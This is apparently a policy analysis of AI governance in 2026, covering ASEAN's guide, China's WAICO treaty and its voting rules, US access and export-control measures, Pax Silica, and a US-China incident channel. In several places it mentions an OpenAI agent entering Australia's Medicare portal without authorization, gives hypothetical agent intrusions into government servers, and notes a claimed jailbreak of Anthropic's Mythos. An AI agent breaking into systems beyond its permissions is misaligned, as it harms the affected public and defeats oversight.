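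The digital ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which then had ten members, issued the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. The guide is voluntary advice for organizations that design or use AI commercially. It sets out seven principles, including transparency, fairness, security and accountability, and ways for companies to manage risk internally. It does not cover military uses. ASEAN added a supplement on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) in 2025.

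ASEAN works by consensus, and its members range from Singapore, which has a large technology sector, to countries with very few AI specialists. All of them could accept a voluntary guide. The guide gives companies and foreign regulators a shared vocabulary for dealing with the region, and it lets ASEAN governments work with the United States, China and the EU without adopting any one model of regulation. It also leaves each member free to go further, as Vietnam did when it passed an AI law in December 2025.

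The guide is less useful in a negotiation over who should oversee frontier AI, because it contains no common position on the question. It recommends that companies behave responsibly and does not claim a role for ASEAN in supervising developers abroad. A Southeast Asian government that wanted more from an American or Chinese developer would have to rely on its own market or another forum.

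## China's World AI Cooperation Organization

By the end of July 2026, seven of ASEAN's 11 members had signed up to a different forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and will host in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and nine more states had signed by November. Any state may apply to join. The organization would have no authority over AI developers. In late November, it was unclear whether the agreement had entered into force.

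### From the 2023 Initiative to the Shanghai agreement

In October 2023, President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short declaration of principles, at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's program of infrastructure projects abroad. The Initiative calls for AI that stays under human control and for testing that matches a system's level of risk, but its most distinctive parts concern relations between states. Under its principles, every country, whatever its size or political system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI, and no one should form exclusive groups to hold others back. The United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China the day before the announcement.

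The Initiative also supported discussions within the UN framework about an international institution to govern AI. China later took a different route, since WAICO is outside the UN system.

The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, took up similar themes in a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025. They wanted the UN at the center of AI governance, a larger voice for developing countries and respect for each state's right to regulate AI under its own laws. They also asked for fair payment when AI companies use other people's content.

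Twenty days later, Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO and presented a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan at the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault et al., 2026) lists six principles from the plan: AI should benefit people, serve development, and stay safe and controllable, while governments should respect one another's sovereignty, treat all countries fairly and cooperate openly. Ma Zhaoxu, a senior Chinese diplomat, said WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

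China spent the next year looking for members. Xi promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders in South Korea on 1 November 2025. In June 2026, officials announced at the launch of a white paper on global governance that preparations were speeding up, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Before the signing, no government had formally announced that it would join, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

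By then the emphasis had moved from guidelines to practical help. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows standards policy in China, lists three priorities for WAICO: building AI capacity in developing countries, matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN. Some members may still care most about standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a body that coordinates communications policy among post-Soviet states, lists harmonizing technical standards first among WAICO's functions.

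### Signatures and ratifications

Eight states signed two weeks after the ceremony, most through their ambassadors in Beijing, as Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
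| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

In November, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun put the total at 38 states, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026). The thirty-eighth state does not appear on the lists published in the summer. SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the first 37 states account for nearly half of the world's land and population. Their share of the population is closer to 40 percent, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

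Chinese officials call all the signatories founding members, but the agreement takes effect only after three states ratify it. That threshold is lower than the five ratifications required for the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which had received one after two years.

China was the first to ratify the agreement, which the Standing Committee of its legislature approved on 6 November in a one-sentence decision published by Xinhua. Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, then signed a decree accepting the agreement, according to an 18 November report by the Russian state broadcaster Vesti. Under the decree, the foreign ministry was to notify China, which as the agreement's depositary keeps the official record of who has joined.

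The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. No third state is known to have ratified the agreement. Iranian officials have already attended a meeting in Beijing that Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls WAICO's first summit. If the agreement was not yet in force, this was a meeting of future members, who could not have taken decisions under its rules.

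### Members, votes and money

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, gives the most detailed public account of the agreement. Article 10 opens membership to all states, and the text sets no criteria. But applicants need the approval of the Council, where all members sit, so they could still be turned down for political reasons. The restriction to states also excludes Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

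The Council may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers. SESEC does not mention observer status for companies or civil society groups. A Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions.

Article 7 requires two-thirds of the members to be present before the Council can decide anything. The Council first tries to reach consensus. If every effort fails, a two-thirds majority of the members "present and voting" is enough. With 38 members, the smallest valid meeting would have 26, and 18 votes would carry a decision if nobody abstained. (Magliveras's own figures for a Council of 29 are slightly too low because he rounds down.)

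No member, including China, has a veto. But if WAICO began work with three members, two of them could hold a meeting and outvote the third. If only two attended, both would have to vote in favor unless one abstained, because one vote is less than two-thirds of two, though Magliveras thinks a single vote could be enough. If China and Russia are among the first three members, they could settle WAICO's working rules between them before most of the other signatories had a vote. The Council of Europe treaty, by contrast, requires its parties to adopt such rules by consensus.

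Members pay annual contributions on a scale that the Council will set. The scale is based on each member's class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which has ten classes and a separate one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay.

Article 9 also lets WAICO accept contributions from outside governments, international organizations, companies and individuals, if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. A frontier developer could therefore help fund the organization. WAICO may also earn revenue from cooperative projects, which Magliveras takes to mean that it could sell services.

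The agreement itself is public, and Klerk.ru reports that Russia's foreign ministry has published it. The gaps are in the rules that the agreement leaves for later, none of which appears to have been published:

- the Council's rules of procedure, including the powers of its chairperson
- the financial regulations and the scale of contributions
- any standards the Council will use when it considers an application
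- the leadership of the Secretariat, which SESEC described as unsettled

A member that dislikes how the Council fills these gaps may leave, but must give at least a year's notice and pay what it owes.

### What WAICO could do about a frontier developer

Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and lists its functions, which include matching supply with demand, building capacity, encouraging open-source development and scientific cooperation, and working with other international organizations. The function closest to oversight is to "align and coordinate" members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Nothing in the list lets WAICO test a model, demand records or penalize a company.

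Magliveras suggests that WAICO might eventually produce binding norms without a new treaty, but he does not identify a clause that would oblige members to follow them. A mandate to align rules only weakly supports a power to impose them. WAICO would more plausibly influence developers through its members' own laws. Each member can set rules for its own market, so if many of them adopted the same safety test, a company would have to pass it to sell in those markets.

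If an agent built by a Chinese developer broke into a Kenyan government server, much as OpenAI's agent entered Australia's Medicare portal, Kenya could raise the matter with China in the Council. That would be useful because Kenya has few other places to press China on AI as a fellow member of a small organization. But none of the organization's listed functions would require China to report the break-in or let anyone inspect the company. If the developer were American, Kenya could not confront its home state there, because the United States would be absent.

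### The claim to supplement the United Nations

China presents WAICO as support for the UN. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) that the organization is independent but follows the purposes of the UN Charter. One of its functions under Article 3 is to promote convergence with the UN's work on AI. According to SESEC, it is also meant to help carry out the Global Digital Compact. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, describes the plan as multilateral and as a response to the Global South, a common name for developing countries.

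UN Secretary-General António Guterres made this claim more credible by attending the ceremony. He spoke at the conference the next day and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies." His attendance was a valuable sign of acceptance for an organization with no record, and Chinese accounts of the signing mention it prominently.

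Guterres's attendance did not give WAICO any UN authority. A Secretary-General cannot make an outside body part of the UN system, and the General Assembly has not voted on WAICO. According to Caixin Global's (2026) automated summary of its own report, Guterres also called for mutually recognized standards on model testing, risk identification and liability, grounded in international law. The agreement does not guarantee these. His term ends in December 2026, and his successor may take a different view.

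One researcher argued in comments published by CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, that WAICO competes for diplomatic influence and was built to normalize China's alternative to rights-based AI governance. That would make WAICO an example of competitive regime creation, in which a new institution is set up to contest an existing one's rules.

The two readings are easier to reconcile if WAICO is meant to compete with Western-led clubs, since it could do that and still cooperate with the UN. China proposed WAICO a month before the General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, so disappointment with those two bodies cannot explain the proposal. China's recorded complaints are about exclusive groups, such as the "small circles" that its ambassador attacked in the Security Council.

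There is less evidence that WAICO contests the clubs' rules. It has made no rules yet, and its stated purposes include safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI, which Western governments also say they want. Another CEIAS contributor doubted that an analysis of WAICO should start with norm-setting.

Even if WAICO cooperates with the UN, it could change how the UN works. Magliveras cites a suggestion that China will use WAICO to influence UN discussions. WAICO's members, who would hold about a fifth of the votes in the General Assembly, could agree on a position before the 2027 consultations on AI governance and defend it together. They might also turn to WAICO first for training and computing power, which the UN has been slow to fund.

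### The study by Guey and colleagues

Guey and colleagues tried to show where WAICO fits among existing institutions. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and they completed the draft in June 2026, a month before the signing. They chose 15 prominent international instruments and institutions, including WAICO, and coded each from a public document on three subjects:

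- **Membership.** They recorded what a state must satisfy to enter, such as shared values, technical capability or location in a region. They also scored breadth from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for a universal body.
- **Formalization.** They scored each case out of five, with a point for every one of these it had: a published charter, a settled list of members, rules for voting, a budget and a secretariat.
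- **Orientation.** They scored the emphasis on seven families of principles as 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of them in an index.

The index is:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive score means that a document emphasizes sovereignty, development and openness more than rights and safety. The EU AI Act scores −2.0, the lowest possible score, so it must have scored 0 on each of sovereignty, development and openness, and 1 on both rights and safety.

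WAICO scores +2.0. The paper gives only the total, which several combinations of marks could produce. One is full marks for sovereignty, development, openness and safety, and none for rights, which gives (1 + 1 + 1) − (0 + 1) = 2. Another is full marks for sovereignty and development only, which gives (1 + 1 + 0) − (0 + 0) = 2. The first fits China's Action Plan better, because safety is one of the plan's stated principles. Two documents can therefore have the same score even if one gets full marks for safety and the other gets none.

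The scale also has three families on the positive side and two on the negative, so a document that gave full weight to all five would score +1 even though it favored neither side.

These are some of the published results:

| Instrument or institution | Entry | Breadth | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Open to all states | 1.00 | +2.0 |
| BRICS statement | Club | 0.40 | +2.0 |
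| China's 2023 Initiative | Open to all states | 1.00 | +1.5 |
| African Union strategy | Regional | 0.33 | +1.5 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Open to all states | 1.00 | +1.0 |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Open to all states | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| Council of Europe treaty | Shared values | 0.40 | −1.5 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | 0.33 | −2.0 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a gap because no existing organization combines an agenda centered on development with membership open to any state, regardless of its values. The only other case in that part of their chart is China's 2023 Initiative, which is a declaration, not an organization.

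How empty the position looks depends on where the cutoff is set. UNESCO's recommendation is also open to all and on the positive side, only half a point behind the 2023 Initiative. A coder who gave it half a point less for safety would score the two equally. The researchers reply that the UN's universal bodies combine development with human rights. This is true of UNESCO, but it means their conclusion depends more on that judgment about human rights than on the numbers.

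They also chose the sample themselves. It leaves out the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that almost every state belongs to and that works to close the digital divide. They argue that it is a technical agency without a general mandate for AI, and that similar bodies would fall near the center of the chart. That may be right, but they did not code these bodies. They did not test whether a second group of coders would reach the same scores, though they released their data so that others can.

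Another problem is that WAICO's score came from China's founding statement, while several others came from negotiated legal texts. A founder can promise openness and development in general terms before anyone has argued about the details. The signed agreement now allows a partial check. The orientation score would probably change little, because development and openness are still prominent in Article 2, and safe and ethical AI is one of four stated purposes. The formalization score, which was one out of five in June, would rise considerably because WAICO now has a charter, voting rules and a list of signatories, with a secretariat and a budget to follow.

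WAICO's breadth score of 1.00 calls for more caution because it describes only the rule on who may join. WAICO has 38 signatories, fewer than the Council of Europe's 46 members.

### The predictions and the actual signatories

The study made three predictions about WAICO. The first was that its members would mostly be developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies. This has held so far, as none of the 37 named signatories belongs to the G7, the EU or the OECD. The prediction was fairly safe, though, because reports of which countries China had invited were already circulating.

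The second was that the founding arrangements would impose no political or values-based condition on membership. The text of Article 10 supports this, but the Council's handling of a difficult application would be a better test.

The third prediction was that WAICO would overlap little with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a group founded in 2020 around human rights and shared democratic values. OECD (2024) describes a plan to combine all OECD and GPAI members in one partnership, which would admit new members only by consensus. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belonged to GPAI and signed the WAICO agreement. Three out of 37 is a small overlap, so the prediction holds numerically.

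The reason Guey and colleagues gave for expecting a small overlap holds up less well. They thought states would sort themselves onto "opposite sides of the field". Serbia, however, hosted GPAI's summit in December 2024, and Georgia has signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Kenya joined the American-led network of AI safety institutes, which the study classifies as screening members by values. Brazil and Indonesia are both applying to join the OECD. These governments seem to want a place in more than one group, which is sensible when it is unclear which one will matter.

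Guey and colleagues use competitive regime creation as their main lens, but they find that the evidence best fits WAICO as a coordinator for the Global South, rather than as a competitor or a complement to the UN. They call it "less a rival rule-book than a caucus with an address". China may well have founded WAICO to challenge the Western clubs, but at least some of its partners have joined without leaving those clubs, which supports the coordinator view.

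### Why states signed or stayed away

Governments have mostly cited access to technology as their reason. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, wanted practical results, including wider access to advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin Global. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, described AI governance as a chance to move beyond zero-sum competition. He also offered to host WAICO's Central Asia office and proposed a "digital bridge" with China.

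Iran has a more specific interest because it is under heavy sanctions. Its representative in Beijing asked for fair and affordable access to models and computing power, and criticized "unilateral coercive measures", the usual diplomatic term for sanctions imposed without UN approval. Iran also proposed a WAICO department for AI ethics, and its representative condemned military uses of AI, which the agreement excludes from WAICO's work.

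*Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026), published in Russia's government newspaper Российская газета, describes the organization as a way to prevent digital inequality. Vesti cites the foreign ministry as saying that AI will be another area of cooperation between Moscow and Beijing. Russia told the Security Council that Western states were over-represented there, a problem it does not have in WAICO.

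China has also offered material benefits. At the Shanghai conference, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, new cooperation centers with regional groups such as ASEAN and the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" that are falling behind. SESEC warns that most members have limited technical ability, so an open organization could still end up spreading Chinese standards. Members that depend on one supplier would find it hard to challenge that supplier over the rules.

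The states that stayed away have said much less. The United States opposes global governance of AI in general, and at the UN's Geneva meeting in July it argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. That argument hardly applies to WAICO, which has no power to regulate, so rivalry with China is a more likely reason for staying away.

Magliveras supposes that EU governments are uninterested in WAICO because they already have the AI Act. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the EU ratified the Council of Europe treaty despite having the Act. Criticism published by CEIAS suggests a political reason. One contributor called Serbia's signature a "wake-up call" for Europe and thought it gave WAICO early legitimacy.

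India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates belong to BRICS and endorsed the 2025 statement, but none of them is among the 37 named signatories. India's absence is the most conspicuous, and India does not appear to have explained its decision publicly. Its long rivalry with China, its promotion of its own AI models, or its membership in Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains, might be enough to explain it. The Emirates has also joined Pax Silica.

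Many governments seem to have come to Shanghai without wanting to sign. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations, against 29 signatories. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke there about cyber fraud and welcomed China's part in a Thai platform for sharing intelligence across borders, but Thailand is not on the published list of signatories. Xi offered the training places to developing countries in general, so a government may be able to get much of what China offers without joining.

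## The United States' coalitions and its talks with China

The United States has stayed out of WAICO and rejects global governance of AI, but it makes its own international arrangements. Because OpenAI, Anthropic and other frontier developers are based in the country, the government can decide which foreigners may use their models. It also leads a supply-chain coalition called Pax Silica, and in September 2026 it agreed with China to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents. None of these arrangements gives another government authority over an American developer.

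### Voluntary access under Executive Order 14409

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a system for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, uses classified tests to decide whether such a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

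These provisions are all voluntary, and under section 3(c) they cannot be read as authority for a mandatory licensing or approval system. The administration had reportedly planned a 90-day period but shortened it after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The order covers fewer risks than governments have raised at the UN. The NSA's tests concern cyber abilities, so a model would not qualify because it could help someone make a pathogen or because it resisted human control. The access period also applies only when a developer plans to release a model. OpenAI's agent entered Australia's Medicare portal about two weeks after Trump signed the order, before the agencies' system was due. Even a working system might have missed the agent, because it was internal. The order does not require developers to report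 incidents.

Tanner and colleagues point out that the order gives officials no purpose for the 30 days beyond identifying covered models. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has separate testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, but it is unclear whether that testing will be linked to the work under the order.

TechTarget, a technology publisher, suggests that companies that hold or want federal contracts may find it hard to refuse access. Three days after the order, Trump signed a national security memorandum telling agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

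On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor that can see a company's internal work might catch problems that pre-release access would miss, such as an unreleased agent on the live internet. But the accord has no legal force, and no foreign government is a party to it.

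### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Ten days after the executive order, the administration turned to a compulsory power, export control law, which lets the Commerce Department require a license before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department can also treat giving such technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to apply these controls to the company's new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An official told Axios that the administration acted because another company claimed it could jailbreak Mythos (get around its safeguards) and because it had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026).

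Anthropic suspended both models for all users a day later. On 26 June, the government let a select group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

The letter did not technically contradict section 3(c), which leaves export control law unchanged. But a company that had declined a request then faced a licensing requirement. CEPA, a Washington think tank on European affairs, considers the intervention inconsistent with the administration's stated policy of voluntary cooperation.

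Other governments learned how much they depended on Washington's decisions. The EU negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, then lost it days after Anthropic offered it. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, Kerry (2026) quotes the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, calling the cutoff "another wake-up call". He also reports that some 46 countries are putting public money into about 135 projects for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that they control themselves.

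At the G7 summit in France that month, Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the latest models. This would give Washington leverage over governments that need the best models for cyber defense. But CEPA notes that a complete ban on foreign users is hard to enforce and that China had reportedly gained access to Mythos anyway. Unpredictable access also makes American AI less attractive to buy. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the cutoff showed officials no longer cared about the strategy behind their own export program (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

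### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, including those for minerals, energy, chips and data centers. Governments join by signing the *Pax Silica Declaration*, a short text that creates no legal duties and uses verbs such as "encourage", "seek" and "intend". The coalition has no voting rules or secretariat.

Ten partners joined Pax Silica at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories in total. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, which endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

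It is not obvious how Pax Silica chooses its members. Bean reports complaints that it is unfocused, centered on the United States and inconsistent because it leaves out Canada and Mexico, though he defends it as the best-placed group of its kind. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, so at least one government saw no need to choose between them.

Members hope to gain technology, investment and a better place in the supply chain. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) mentions closer coordination with partners and new opportunities for European business. Signatories also say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. That promise was weak in June because Lutnick's ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models was still in force when the ten newcomers joined.

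Funding is modest so far. On 1 July, the State Department invited bids for the Pax Fund, which draws on money from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 American law that subsidizes chip-making. The department expected to make three awards of $1 million to $50 million. The awards would pay for a platform that verifies where chips and minerals come from and speeds them through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama.

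Membership in Pax Silica can also have local drawbacks. The Philippines expects to sign by the end of 2026 and has offered a 4,000-acre industrial site north of Manila. *Philstar*'s report *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) describes a controversy over environmental damage and the possible displacement of farming and fishing communities there.

On 15 November, ten participants went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. They were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. They plan working groups on five subjects, including "SI security and resilience". That group could discuss how to test models, but theft and sabotage seem more likely topics because most of the declaration is about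 protecting technology and infrastructure from hostile interference.

The next day, the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licenses to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Singapore was included even though it had signed the San Francisco Declaration. The rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, it is meant to stop Chinese firms from using such chips through data centers in other countries.

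### The AI Opportunity Partnership and oversight

At the June summit, the United States and 34 other governments also signed a *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. It is separate from the Pax Silica Declaration, which has fewer signatories and contains less about regulation. Signatories of the joint statement support "pro-innovation" rules, more private investment and joint exports of AI technology. None of them promised to repeal a law, and the wording is softer than the summary in MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), which describes a commitment to growth over strict regulation.

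| Text | Signatories | Main subject | Duties on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 24 after the June 2026 summit | Secure supply chains | None |
| AI Opportunity Partnership statement, June 2026 | 35 | Growth, investment and light regulation | None |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure | None; a working group on security is planned |

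Neither of the June summit's two texts provides for oversight of models or requires developers to show their models to anyone or report incidents. The Pax Silica Declaration mentions frontier models once, in a list of supply-chain components that also includes logistics and minerals refining. The joint statement mentions testing only as something companies and citizens should be able to do in a favorable regulatory climate.

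A supply-chain coalition could still be used to oversee frontier AI. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, and Pax Silica includes Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which all have important roles in making chips or the machines that produce them. Members could agree to sell chips only to developers that accept safety tests. I have seen no sign that any member has proposed this, and it would be hard to reconcile with the light regulation they endorsed in June.

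### The incident channel with China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes that meeting as mostly "setting up the table" and says no concrete cooperation followed. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume talks during Trump's visit to China that year.

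Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel at their Washington summit in late September 2026. In the announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's statement used "AI" throughout.

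Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. By that definition, there would be nothing to report yet through a channel for "SI incidents". The White House uses the term for AI in general, so the two descriptions probably cover the same events.

It matters more that neither statement defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether the term includes a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Specialists interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest different thresholds:

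- Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an agent that gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- His colleague Melanie Sisson says an incident that affected the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders.

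The Medicare intrusion would probably have met Triolo's test if it had happened in China, but not Chan's. A low threshold could produce many trivial reports, but with a high one, a government might not learn of an incident until the damage was done.

Triolo points out that for either version to work, both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to them. Otherwise an American official could not warn Beijing about an incident a developer had kept to itself, as OpenAI did for weeks with the Medicare intrusion.

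### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Afterward he announced an agreement on military AI instead. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should take part in any military decisions AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

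The Chinese account was less specific. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's version, but Xinhua did not mention military decisions or confirm an agreement about them. Joe Biden and Xi had set a precedent in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover far more, although nobody has explained what counts as a "major" action or how either government would check the other.

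Accounts of the meeting do not report that the incident channel had opened. The new American chip rule took effect the same day, and China had already threatened countermeasures. HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* quotes Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, who thinks China aimed "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Trump and Xi may return to the subject in December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

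### What two states can settle

The United States and China could achieve a good deal without other countries. The UN's scientific panel estimates that the United States holds about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. Each can also enforce its laws against its own developers. If both required the same safety test, most frontier developers would have to take it, and neither government would need to worry that the test was making its own companies fall behind.

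Specialists expect more limited cooperation. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. It would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Excluding them seems sensible, since those are the subjects on which either side would have to give up an advantage.

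Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing mechanism that draws on the military maritime talks the two countries began in 1998. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. The two governments may lack the staff to run even this mechanism. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither has a single institution with the ability to evaluate models, authority over national security and access to top leaders.

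Two states cannot legally bind a third without its consent, but if the two leading home states agree on what counts as a dangerous model or a reportable incident, other countries may have to live with the definition because they use the same models. This has happened with other technologies. In 1967, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons won some changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament, but India considered the result discriminatory and never joined.

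Governments outside the AI talks have similar grounds for objecting. The channel is for notifying Washington and Beijing. If an American AI agent broke into a hospital system in Malaysia, nothing announced so far would require anyone to tell the Malaysian government. The two powers could also agree on rules that protect their lead, such as limits on the release of open models that poorer countries can use cheaply.

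### The American case and its critics

The American government can act quickly when it works alone or with partners it has chosen. It cut off foreign access to two models with a single letter, and Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration about supply chains, attracted 24 signatories in about six months. Negotiators of the Council of Europe's AI treaty took roughly two years to agree on a text that is still not in force. The comparison overstates Pax Silica's success, because governments give up very little by signing a non-binding declaration.

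The administration also argues, as Kratsios did in the Security Council, that its AI policy is accountable to American voters. Voters can remove a president whose AI policy they dislike, but not a majority in the General Assembly. The argument would be stronger if Congress had made the rules, but the executive order, the letter to Anthropic and the accord all came from the executive branch. Kerry wants Congress to replace what he calls "haphazard lurches" with legislation on safety, transparency and privacy.

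The third part of the case is distrust of rivals. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the administration used its 2025 AI Action Plan to accuse many international efforts of promoting "burdensome regulations" and to warn of growing Chinese influence over them. The administration would rather spread American standards by exporting American technology. Talks with China are consistent with this position because they give Beijing no vote on what an American company may do.

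Critics reply that the same is true of everyone else. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden leaked details of American surveillance in 2013, recalls that President Obama calmed Americans but alarmed people everywhere else by saying that one program did not apply to US citizens. He thinks the ban on foreign users of Anthropic's models similarly "brands allies as adversaries". Chatham House adds that shutting out foreign AI safety institutes weakens the shared evidence and trust that governments would need in a crisis.

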